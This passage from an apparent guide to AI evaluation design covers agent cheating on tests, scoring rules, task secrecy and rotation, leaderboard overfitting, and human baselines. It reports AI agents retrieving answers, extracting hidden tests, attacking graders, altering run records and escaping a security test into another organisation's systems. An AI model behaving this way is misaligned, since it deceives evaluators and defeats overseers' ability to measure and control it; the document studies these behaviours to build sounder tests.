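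These records come from models released by 2025, but more recent results suggest that attempts to cheat remain widespread. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a British government study of security tasks tried prohibited shortcuts.

### Isolation and clear rules

To keep agents from obtaining answers, the designer can delete later versions of the code, solution files and other revealing material from the environment, and restrict internet access. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the center is moving its coding tests fully offline. Its security tests will still let agents install software and visit approved websites, because people doing this work would also consult documentation. A complete ban on internet access could make an agent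 look less capable than it would be in practice.

The designer can protect the grader by keeping its files out of the agent's reach and running extra tests with values the agent hasn't seen. An agent that has written code to produce only the expected outputs will fail the extra tests.

Isolating an agent from existing fixes can lower its score. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, relays the coding company Cursor's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor closed off both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding the same kind of copying.

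The 14.1-point drop is much smaller than the 63% would suggest. If the model had needed the retrieved fix every time, its score would have dropped to about 32%. It could apparently solve most of those tasks without help, so a retrieved fix in a run record doesn't prove that the agent lacked the ability. Shao and colleagues propose reporting this kind of difference directly, by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it. They found gaps of 0.45 to 1.00 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the cases where they could make the comparison.

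Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models escaped from a security test and broke into another organisation's systems. OpenAI, which was running the test, first reported that the models had reached the answers, but independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scorer. The models had also altered some of the run records. An evaluator therefore needs a separate log of what enters and leaves the test environment, kept where the agent can't change it.

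The instructions should also specify which methods are off limits. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench banned looking up any further information about a vulnerability, although human researchers would normally download the software's source code. The new instructions allow agents to inspect the source code but not to look up existing attacks. They also state that achieving the required effect without using the named vulnerability counts as a failure.

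Angulo and colleagues don't accept such instructions as a safeguard, because instructions work only if the agent follows them. This is a good reason not to rely on them to prevent cheating. But evaluators still need clear rules to decide which runs to fail, and CAISI found that better instructions also reduced false alarms when it reviewed transcripts.

### Reviewing transcripts

A transcript records an agent's messages, commands and results during a run. Long runs produce too much text for people to read in full, and spot checks can easily miss rare behaviour, so CAISI has several AI models review each transcript and combines their judgements. It began with reviewers that flagged too much, and people then checked the flagged cases and refined the criteria. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating.

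A suspicious action doesn't by itself make a score misleading. Shao and colleagues require evidence that the test exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the affected work received credit. If an agent opens a file of answers but submits something unrelated, the case meets only part of this standard. A score can also be misleading when the agent made no attempt to deceive the grader, for example when a faulty grader gives full marks to an empty submission.

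Reviewers should also confirm that the grader worked. Jarmak distinguishes whether a grader ran properly on the right submission from whether it can tell good work from bad. An evaluator who sees only the final score can't tell a crash recorded as a zero from a failure by the agent.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When reviewers find cheating, the evaluator must decide how to score it. In June 2026, this decision changed the estimate of one model's ability more than twentyfold. METR (2026) ran its software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated in the same harness. In some runs the model extracted information about the hidden tests, and in another it found source code that revealed the expected answer.

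METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the usual rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure is far above the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

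An invented example shows why the rule for scoring cheating matters. An agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours. It solves three, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the four count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out. Its 50% time horizon would therefore be under 20 hours by the first rule, over 20 hours by the second, and exactly 20 hours by the third. Only the longest tasks provide information about a very long horizon, so a few decisions about how to score them can change the estimate a lot.

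Counting cheating as failure is the right rule for measuring how much acceptable work an agent delivered, because a company that has to discard a dishonest result gains nothing from the agent's unused ability. But the resulting score probably underestimates that ability, because the agent may have cheated on tasks it could have solved.

If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the agent gets a pass by any means. This could interest someone testing a grader's security, but it gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. The score is a best-case estimate of ability, accurate only if the agent could have solved every task on which it cheated.

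Leaving out the attempts in which the agent cheated gives a fair estimate only if the agent would otherwise have succeeded on them as often as on comparable honest attempts. An agent that cheats mainly when it is stuck will look too capable, because the evaluator has removed many of its likely failures. In METR's case, this rule also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

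All three rules count undetected cheating as success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks with the same budget would give a better estimate of ability. The evaluator should still publish the original rate of cheating, because it helps people decide how closely to supervise the agent. That rate depends on the test as well as the model, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can influence it.

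METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work, but based this on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

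## Keeping tasks secret and rotating them

Once a task works, its designer has to decide who may see it and how long to keep using it. Secrecy keeps a task out of training data, but an agent has to read the task to attempt it, so every test exposes it a little more.

### Public, semi-private and private tasks

ARC Prize, a nonprofit, runs the ARC-AGI tests, in which a solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. It publishes some of the tasks and withholds the rest at two levels of secrecy. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

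| Set | Who can see the tasks | What reaches an AI company's servers | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Everything, possibly before training | The system can solve published tasks |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and companies whose models it tests | The tasks and the model's answers | The system can solve unpublished tasks, if the company didn't keep them from earlier tests |
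| Private | A few trusted people | Nothing, if the system is self-contained | The system can solve tasks its makers almost certainly never saw |

ARC Prize has a semi-private set because many leading models run only on company servers, so testing them requires sending the tasks to those companies. It requires each company to agree not to retain any data, and it keeps web search off because a search could leak part of a task. ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is still possible over time. Outsiders can't confirm that a company deleted the tasks, and a company that kept them could write its own answer key, since people can solve ARC tasks.

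The private set is for self-contained programs entered in the ARC Prize competition. ARC Prize's *ARC AGI 2* puts the probability of a leak from this set near zero. But a company that won't hand over its model can't enter it, so most of the leading commercial models have no scores on the best-protected tasks.

ARC Prize further limits the exposure of its tasks by testing only selected models. It expects commercial providers seeking a test to earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with so many paying customers needs a model that works well on more than one test. This makes it harder for a small company to get a verified score. Its main route is to publish its whole system and hope ARC Prize selects it for checking.

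ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private tasks. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked, but the gap can also narrow without any leak if a model solves nearly everything in both sets. In ARC-AGI-3, the semi-private tasks are easier than the public ones, so a leak would widen the gap instead.

Differences in difficulty make this comparison harder. ARC-AGI-1's public tasks seemed easier than its private ones, and ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists contamination, overfitting, small samples and uneven difficulty as possible reasons. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize matched the difficulty of the sets to within about one percentage point, and it now accepts an open-source system's score if the public and semi-private results are within three points of each other. But a 50% score on 120 tasks has a standard error of 4.6 points,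 so a system with no unfair advantage on the public tasks could fail this check by chance.

Even perfect secrecy has limited benefits. Angulo and colleagues point out that it prevents only direct contamination. The few private tests that Akhtar and colleagues studied were as saturated as public ones.

### Encryption, canary strings and access logs

Encryption protects stored tasks from web crawlers and from anyone who copies the files but doesn't have the key. A designer can post an encrypted archive publicly and give researchers the password. But the harness has to decrypt a task before the model can read it, so encryption doesn't protect a task once it is sent to a model on a company's servers. If the password is also public, an agent with web access might find it and open the archive during a test.

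A canary string is a unique marker, usually a long random code, that the designer puts in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the marker and remove any document that contains it. This works only if developers run the search and copies of the test keep the marker. Someone who retypes or translates a task, or posts a screenshot of it, will probably leave the marker out.

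Outsiders can also ask a model to complete the marker. A model that can do so was probably trained on a document containing the marker, though perhaps not on the tasks or their answers. Failure proves little, because models don't memorise everything in their training data. The marker should go in the files rather than the agent's instructions, because an agent that saw it there could tell it was taking a test.

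Access logs record who opened each task and when. The designer can use them to narrow down the possible sources after a leak, and to retire tasks that too many people or companies have received. But the logs don't record what someone did with a task after opening it. The designer can also give each recipient slightly different wording, so that a leaked copy points to its source.

### Overfitting by repeated submission

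A developer can fit a test without seeing any of its tasks, because every score reveals something about them. In this invented example, a test has 100 hidden tasks, and a developer makes 20 submissions that each have a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The highest of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean:

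expected best score = 50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59%

If the developer reports only this score, the agent appears nine points better than it is, because its expected score on new tasks is still 50%. The expected best score is about 56% with five submissions, and about 55% with 20 submissions on 400 tasks.

Scores of real submissions usually vary less than this, because some tasks are easy for every version of an agent and others are too hard for all of them. If each submission had a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of the test and a 10% chance for each task in the other half, the standard error would be 3 points and the expected best score of 20 submissions would be about 56%.

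Developers can gain more by using each score to plan the next submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a contest with hidden yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined list does well on the questions used for the leaderboard but no better than chance on any others. A developer who keeps only the prompt changes that raised the score is doing something similar, perhaps without meaning to.

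One defence is to keep a second hidden set of tasks and score entries on it only once. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, ranks teams on one part of the hidden data during a contest and on another part at the end, which protects only the final ranking. ARC Prize (2025) did the same in its competition that year, using semi-private tasks for the live ranking and private tasks for the final results.

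### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep the live ranking accurate by releasing a new score only after a clear improvement. They describe it in terms of error rates, but it works the same way with scores:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, such as five points.
2. A team makes a submission, and the organiser scores it on the hidden tasks without releasing the result.
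3. If this is the team's first submission, or if it beats the team's best released score by more than the margin, the organiser rounds the result to the nearest multiple of the margin and releases it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the organiser shows the old best score again.

Suppose a team's hidden scores are 50, 54, 57 and 59. With a five-point margin, the team sees 50, 50, 55 and 55. It can't tell whether its second submission was slightly better or worse than the first, so it can't build on small gains that may be luck.

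If k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden tasks, the worst-case errors grow roughly as follows:

ordinary leaderboard: √(k / n)

Ladder: (log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Extra submissions therefore add much less error under the Ladder. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically. It compares a new submission with the previous best, task by task, and requires an improvement of more than one standard error.

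They tested this version with a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers. The ordinary leaderboard soon showed large false gains, while the Ladder showed only a small one. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle. Because that contest had little overfitting to begin with, the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already reliable, but it doesn't show that the Ladder would prevent overfitting in a real contest.

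A team can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt's alternative tracks the best score for each place in the ranking instead of for each team, so it doesn't matter who owns which account.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose the reusable holdout, which compares hidden data with data the developer can already see. Applied to a test with public and hidden tasks, it would work like this:

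1. The organiser sets a threshold, such as four points, and a budget for the number of times it will reveal a hidden score.
2. The developer submits a system, and the organiser scores it on both sets.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, the organiser returns the public score. The developer learns only that the hidden score is close to it.
4. If they differ by more, the organiser returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
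5. When the budget runs out, the organiser stops answering.

The organiser also adds noise to the threshold so that a developer can't work out the hidden score by finding exactly where the answers change.

Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on random data, where no prediction rule could be right more than half the time. An analyst had 10,000 visible examples, 10,000 hidden ones and 10,000 variables, and chose the 500 variables that seemed most useful in both sets. The resulting rule scored over 63% accuracy on the same hidden examples. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true 50%. When the team added 20 variables that did help prediction, the analyst could still find a good rule.

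Neither method's guarantee is much use for a test of 100 tasks. With a five-point margin and 20 submissions, a test would need more than 30,000 tasks under Blum and Hardt's formula to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the leaderboard is within ten points of the truth. Actual errors would usually be much smaller than this worst case. The reusable holdout also needs public and hidden tasks of equal difficulty, so an honest system could use up the budget on ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize expects the two scores to differ by up to 15 points. Designers of small tests can still use the main idea of releasing fewer and coarser scores.

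### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows that selective reporting can bias a ranking even when there are no fixed tasks to leak. Visitors write their own prompts, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased models there in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Developers could test many variants and publish only the score of the one they released.

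To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from choosing the best of many variants, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

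Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. In its own simulation, based on real votes, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and new votes would shrink it further. Arena also noted that the identical copies' ratings had overlapping margins of error. It denied favouring large companies and pointed out that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024.

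Arena is right that the identical copies show only noise, and its estimate of the gain from luck is more convincing than the paper's. But luck is only part of the problem. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena's reply, argues that variants can differ in quality and that a benchmark should help developers find the best one. This argument holds only if voters prefer the qualities people care about. A developer who tries 27 variants may find the one whose style voters like most, and its rating could stay high after any number of new votes even if the model is no better at anything else.

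The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response ignored the hidden scores, which would have helped people judge developers' performance. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Neither side is neutral, and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

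Arena adopted a milder remedy. The policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately. If a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes reduce the effect of luck, but developers can still choose among variants and keep the other scores hidden.

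### A rotation schedule

However carefully a designer protects tasks, exposure builds up. ARC Prize responds by releasing a new version of its test roughly once a year. A designer can instead replace part of the test at a time. In this invented schedule, a test has 100 tasks in four groups of 25, and each quarter a new group replaces the oldest:

| Quarter | Groups in use | Tasks shared with quarter 1 |
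|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 100 |
| 2 | B, C, D, E | 75 |
| 3 | C, D, E, F | 50 |
| 4 | D, E, F, G | 25 |
| 5 | E, F, G, H | 0 |

Half the original tasks remain after two quarters and none after four. Tasks shared by consecutive quarters help analysts link their scores.

**Rate.** This schedule needs 100 new tasks a year, which would cost $750,000 at the $7,500 per problem that Epoch AI offered for FrontierMath Tier 4. Replacing ten tasks a quarter would cost $300,000 a year, but each task would stay in use for two and a half years, long enough for developers to train several generations of models. The right rate depends mostly on how many companies receive the tasks and how often. A test that runs twice a year on the designer's own computers can change slowly.

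Retiring the oldest tasks first puts a firm limit on how long each task is exposed. If the designer instead picked 25 tasks to retire at random each quarter, about 32 of the original 100 would still be in use after a year. The designer should retire a leaked task immediately, whatever its age.

Retiring tasks because agents solve them distorts the score. Suppose an agent solves 60 of a test's 100 tasks, and the designer replaces 25 of those 60 with new tasks of average difficulty. The agent solves 15 of the new ones, so its score falls to 50% even though its ability hasn't changed. A designer who wants to remove easy tasks has to correct for this when linking scores from the old and new versions.

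Publishing retired tasks lets outsiders look for faults and check past scores. It also gives developers examples to train on, which could inflate scores on new tasks that closely resemble the old ones. The designer should therefore publish a retired task only when no variant of it is in use.

ARC Prize tells developers that its tests are not a tool for improving their models, and it bases each score on a single run. For the invented test, the designer could allow each developer one scored submission per quarter and publish every result. If developers could instead make four submissions per quarter and publish only the best, the published score for an agent with a true success rate of 50% would be about 55% on average. Developers who need more feedback can practise on retired tasks.

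The designer also has to choose when to run the tests. If every developer submits in the same week each quarter, all the agents face the same tasks with the same exposure, but a model released the following week has to wait almost three months. A compromise is to score new models immediately on part of the test and keep the rest for the quarterly comparison.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Hidden tasks can contain faults that nobody outside the organisation that keeps them can find. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro covered only the public part. Most of FrontierMath's problems were hidden, and its errors might have been found sooner if more people had been able to read them. A developer who gets a low score on a hidden test also can't show that the grader was wrong.

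Outside reviewers who sign confidentiality agreements can check some of the live tasks. The designer should let them choose the tasks at random and include tasks that agents passed. A small review can reveal a widespread problem but will often miss a rare one. If 10 of 100 tasks are faulty, reviewers who read 20 have about a 90% chance of finding at least one fault. If only two are faulty, the chance falls to 36%.

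ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its scoring, security and publication rules but don't check every result. Such a panel can catch a bad policy but may miss an incorrect answer key.

Rotation reduces the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny because the designer can eventually publish every task. In the invented schedule, outsiders could examine the first group after one quarter and all the original tasks after a year. People may have relied on the scores by then, so the designer should correct past results when someone finds a fault in a task. A year is too long to wait when a test informs a decision to release a dangerous system, so confidential review beforehand is worth the added risk of a leak.

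### Who should hold the tasks

A developer that pays for a test has reason to want access to it, and may be good at finding its faults. But access also lets the developer train on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and outsiders can't rule this out. Epoch AI could at least look for signs of such training on FrontierMath, which OpenAI paid for, because it had withheld some of the Tier 4 problems from OpenAI and could compare results on those with results on the problems OpenAI had.

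ARC Prize also accepts money and computing credits from AI companies, but its policy is not to give donors access to unpublished tasks. It names its donors, and staff with a financial interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing that company's models. It commits to publishing results within 30 days of a model's release, which prevents a donor from delaying a bad score. ARC Prize set these rules itself, and it still depends on the companies it tests for some of its funding. A government institute could hold the tasks without needing donations from AI companies, though it might still need their cooperation to test unreleased models.

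An independent holder is better for any test whose scores will be used to compare companies. The contract should give the holder control over the tasks and the publication date, and require it to disclose who paid and who had access. If the funder insists on seeing some tasks, the holder should choose them at random and report separate scores for the tasks the funder has and hasn't seen.

Even if an independent organization holds the tasks, they may not stay secret once they are sent to a company's servers. If anyone can download the model's files, the holder can run the model on its own computers instead. For other models, the developer would have to trust the holder with the model, or both would have to use a secure facility that neither controls. Until developers agree to one of these arrangements, an independently held test of those models is at best semi-private.

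## Collecting a human baseline

Sound graders and secret tasks make a score more trustworthy, but a reader still needs something to compare it with. A human baseline can provide this if the designer reports who the people were and how they worked, but many designers don't. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues published recommendations and a checklist for human baselines, and used the checklist to review 115 existing ones. They concluded that the methods used in these baselines were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm claims about models outperforming people.

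McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew on that work in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Citing Wei and colleagues, they note that baselines often rest on small samples, that designers sometimes give people a shorter test to save money, and that a report may describe a model as "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were.

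### Choosing the people

Who to test depends on the claim the designer wants to make. Designers can test members of the public to show that a task needs no special knowledge, or working professionals to judge whether an agent could do part of their job. Testing top experts shows how an agent compares with the best human work, but they are scarce and expensive.

METR chose professionals for its human baseline. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein explained that timing random passers-by on programming tasks wouldn't be very useful, because they don't do such work. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that timing experts can hide how difficult a task is. People who know how to solve a simple differential equation may need only a couple of minutes, about as long as most people need to multiply 67 by 34 by hand. Rein replied that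 METR wants to remove the effect of expertise, since models already answer questions that few people can and still fail at long, ordinary jobs. A test designer who wants to measure rare knowledge would need a different baseline, such as the share of the public who can solve each task.

Skilled programmers work much faster on a project they already know. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave a few real problems from METR's code to outside contractors and to the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Overall, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, so a task rated at one hour for a contractor might take a maintainer between 3 and 12 minutes. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The ratio is rough because there were so few problems, but these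 results suggest that METR's time horizons describe the work of a skilled newcomer better than that of an experienced employee.

### Recruiting and screening

The number of people needed depends on how much their working times vary. In an invented example, three skilled people finish a task in one, two and four hours, and one standard deviation in skilled people's times is a factor of two. The geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three times, is two hours. METR uses the geometric mean because a few very slow people affect it less than they would an ordinary mean. With three people, the 95% interval around it runs from about 55 minutes to 4.4 hours. With twelve people and the same geometric mean, the interval would be about 80 minutes to three hours.

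McCaslin and colleagues recommend that designers calculate the sample size in advance and disclose any feature of recruitment that could bias the sample, such as drawing every expert from one research group. Designers can find skilled people quickly through staff members' professional contacts, but these contacts may be faster or more motivated than others with the same job title. Advertising through several channels reduces this risk but requires more screening.

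A short paid trial on a task outside the test lets the designer check people's skills before they see any real tasks. The designer should set the passing standard beforehand. Removing people after they do badly on the test itself would raise the baseline and make agents look worse. If the test is private, every participant also needs to sign a confidentiality agreement, because each one could leak the tasks.

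### Setting pay

People who rush or lose interest produce a low baseline, which makes an agent look more capable than it is. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask designers to report incentives and any signs of poor effort. In their sample answer for an imaginary test, experts earn $200 an hour plus $50 to $200 for higher scores, and rate their own effort afterwards.

The bonus should reward whatever the baseline measures. If the baseline measures how good people's work can be in eight hours, a bonus for finishing early will encourage them to submit before they have done their best. If it measures how long the work takes, people need a reason to finish promptly, but also a reason to persist with a hard task when an easier one would pay better.

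### Matching the agent's conditions

People and agents should have the same instructions, files and grader wherever possible. METR's contractors worked in the same software environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices to check for cheating. A designer may still need to give people a different interface. An agent can easily submit an answer as a line of code, but a biologist might need a form with text boxes. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to disclose such differences.

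An unfamiliar setup can inflate people's times, especially on short tasks. METR staff watched 50 recordings and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. An agent with a good harness may have little of this overhead. A practice task can teach people the submission process before the timer starts, and the designer can record reading time separately.

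METR used different conditions for the three groups of tasks behind its original time-horizon estimates:

| Tasks | People | Goal | Use of the human results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST: 97 software tasks, from 1 minute to 30 hours | Outside professionals | Reach a target score, with a bonus for speed | Times of successful attempts set each task's length |
| RE-Bench: 7 machine-learning research tasks | The same pool | Get the best score possible in eight hours | Average score after 7 to 9 hours sets the agents' pass mark |
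| SWAA: 66 single-step tasks, from 1 to 30 seconds | METR staff | Choose or fill in an answer | Times of successful attempts set each task's length |

METR built a separate web application for SWAA because its usual setup added seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, which is too much when timing a task that takes two seconds.

The designer should pilot time limits with people, since a limit that is generous for an agent may be too short for a person. The designer should also count active working time and allow breaks. People usually can't repeat a task, because they remember the answer. METR could run each agent about eight times on a task, but it needed a new person for each human attempt.

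### Deciding whether people may use AI

Banning AI tools keeps the human baseline comparable from year to year. Allowing them may be more realistic, because many professionals now work with AI, but the result then depends on which model they use. METR banned AI tools for HCAST and removed attempts in which people used them anyway. RE-Bench participants could use AI, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the human scores.

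A small experiment shows how much the choice of model can matter. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. If a designer records only "AI allowed", nobody can tell whether a later group was faster because its people were more skilled or because its model was better.

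To compare agents with unaided people, the designer should ban AI use and check screen recordings for it. A second group that uses a named model is a better comparison for deciding whether a company should replace an AI-assisted employee with an agent. An average across both groups would not accurately describe either one.

### Recording and reporting every attempt

The designer should record the time spent, the score and the reason for stopping for everyone who starts a task. Suppose ten people start a task, six succeed, two fail and two quit. The success rate is 60% of those who started but 75% of those who finished, and a report that gives only the six successful times omits both figures. The reason for stopping matters because someone who quit from boredom gives less evidence about a task's difficulty than someone who got stuck after working for eight hours. METR uses only successful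 times, which tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are.

The STREAM standard has two levels of credit for each part of a baseline report:

| Part | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Their number and qualifications | How the designer recruited them, including likely sources of bias |
| Results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and differences from the agents' test |
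| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives and time actually spent on a typical question |

A designer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which scores would be concerning. They warn against relying only on comparisons with other models, because each new model may look slightly more dangerous than the last while the absolute level of danger keeps rising.

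*STREAM* sets rules for reporting, so a designer could earn full credit by honestly describing a poor baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard, including the parts on baselines. The developers reported many details inconsistently and a few not at all.

### METR's baselines in numbers

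METR collected more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, for its original time-horizon study. The professionals who made these attempts had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin, citing METR's paper on HCAST, reports that the wider HCAST project involved 140 people and 563 attempts, or about four per person.

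Kwa and colleagues report 286 successful human attempts on the longer tasks but give two different totals for attempts. The main text lists 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, for a success rate of 51%, while the appendix lists roughly 460 HCAST attempts, for a rate of 62%. On SWAA, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%, but METR had removed five of the original 71 tasks because more than one person failed them. Removing those tasks is reasonable if the aim is to remove unclear questions, but it also makes people look more reliable than they were on the original set.

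In all, 148 of the 169 tasks had human baselines, and METR's researchers estimated the lengths of the other 21.

### ARC Prize's public panels

ARC Prize used people mainly to check that its puzzles were solvable without special training. For ARC-AGI-2, it tested more than 400 members of the public in person and kept a task only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. Because of this rule, its leaderboard lists the human panel at 100%, although the average participant scored about 60%.

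This rule is also easier to pass when more people see a task. Suppose 30% of people can solve a puzzle. The chance that at least two succeed is 35% if four people try it and 85% if ten do. Designers should either show each task to the same number of people or replace the rule with a minimum success rate.

In ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games without instructions, human results enter the score directly. Under the rule ARC Prize published at the launch in March 2026, the reference for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among people playing for the first time. The agent's credit depended on this formula, up to a maximum:

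level score = (human reference actions / agent's actions)²

If the reference is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 earns 25% for that level. A person who finished the level in 30 actions would earn only 44%. The formula thus compares agents with unusually efficient players. If ARC Prize had used the median person as its reference, agents would have scored higher for the same play.

METR's baseline is harder to collect than ARC Prize's because it needs specialists and much longer sessions. But it puts tasks of very different lengths on one scale, while ARC Prize's solvability check shows only that people can do each task.

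### Witkin's objections to METR's sample

Witkin argues that METR's human times are too weak to support its time-horizon graph. The 286 successful attempts amount to about three per task, and METR's HCAST team recruited mainly through its employees' professional network. He considers it unscientific to generalise from this group to all software engineers, let alone all people.

METR's researchers describe their pool as skilled professionals. They don't claim it represents all engineers, and they accept that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. They argue that small samples matter less than they seem to, because random errors partly cancel across tasks whose lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000. In the invented example above, three people's times gave a very imprecise estimate for one task. Across 97 such tasks, the error in the average length would be about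 4% if the errors were independent.

Recruiting from one network could create an error that hiring more people from that network wouldn't correct. If METR's contacts were all twice as fast as the professionals it wanted to represent, every task would look half as long as it should. Every model's time horizon would also be halved, but the rate at which time horizons grow would stay the same.

An independent reanalysis supports this distinction. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time of the horizons by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they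 had, the longest tasks would look too short relative to the others, which could distort the growth rate as well. METR's researchers have also acknowledged that most of the longer tasks lack baselines, so they could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, so those who took longer earned more. By his account, METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, and people who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time everyone spent on the task. The fastest person got a further bonus of the full rate times that average.

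A hypothetical contractor earns $80 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average. Finishing in six hours pays $480 plus a $160 bonus, or $640. Finishing in three hours pays $400, or $720 if nobody is faster. A slow worker can earn more in total, as Witkin says, but earns $107 an hour, while the fast one earns at least $133. Someone who can move on to another paid task therefore has a reason to hurry.

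Kwa and colleagues report that their pay scheme encouraged people to make a quick guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Some people may have stretched out their work while others quit too soon, and the published times can't show which was more common. A designer could find out by randomly assigning people to different pay schemes on the same tasks.

Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment, and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. Kwa and colleagues reply that performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. Rein concedes that even the messier tasks specify what to do, although working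 that out is often a large part of the job.

METR has the stronger argument about the growth rate on its own tasks, unless more skilled people did the harder tasks, which hasn't been tested. Witkin is right to object when someone treats a particular model's horizon as a precise measure of what it could do in a workplace. A larger and more representative sample of people would make the horizon more accurate, but the tasks would still differ from real jobs.

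### The cost of longer tasks

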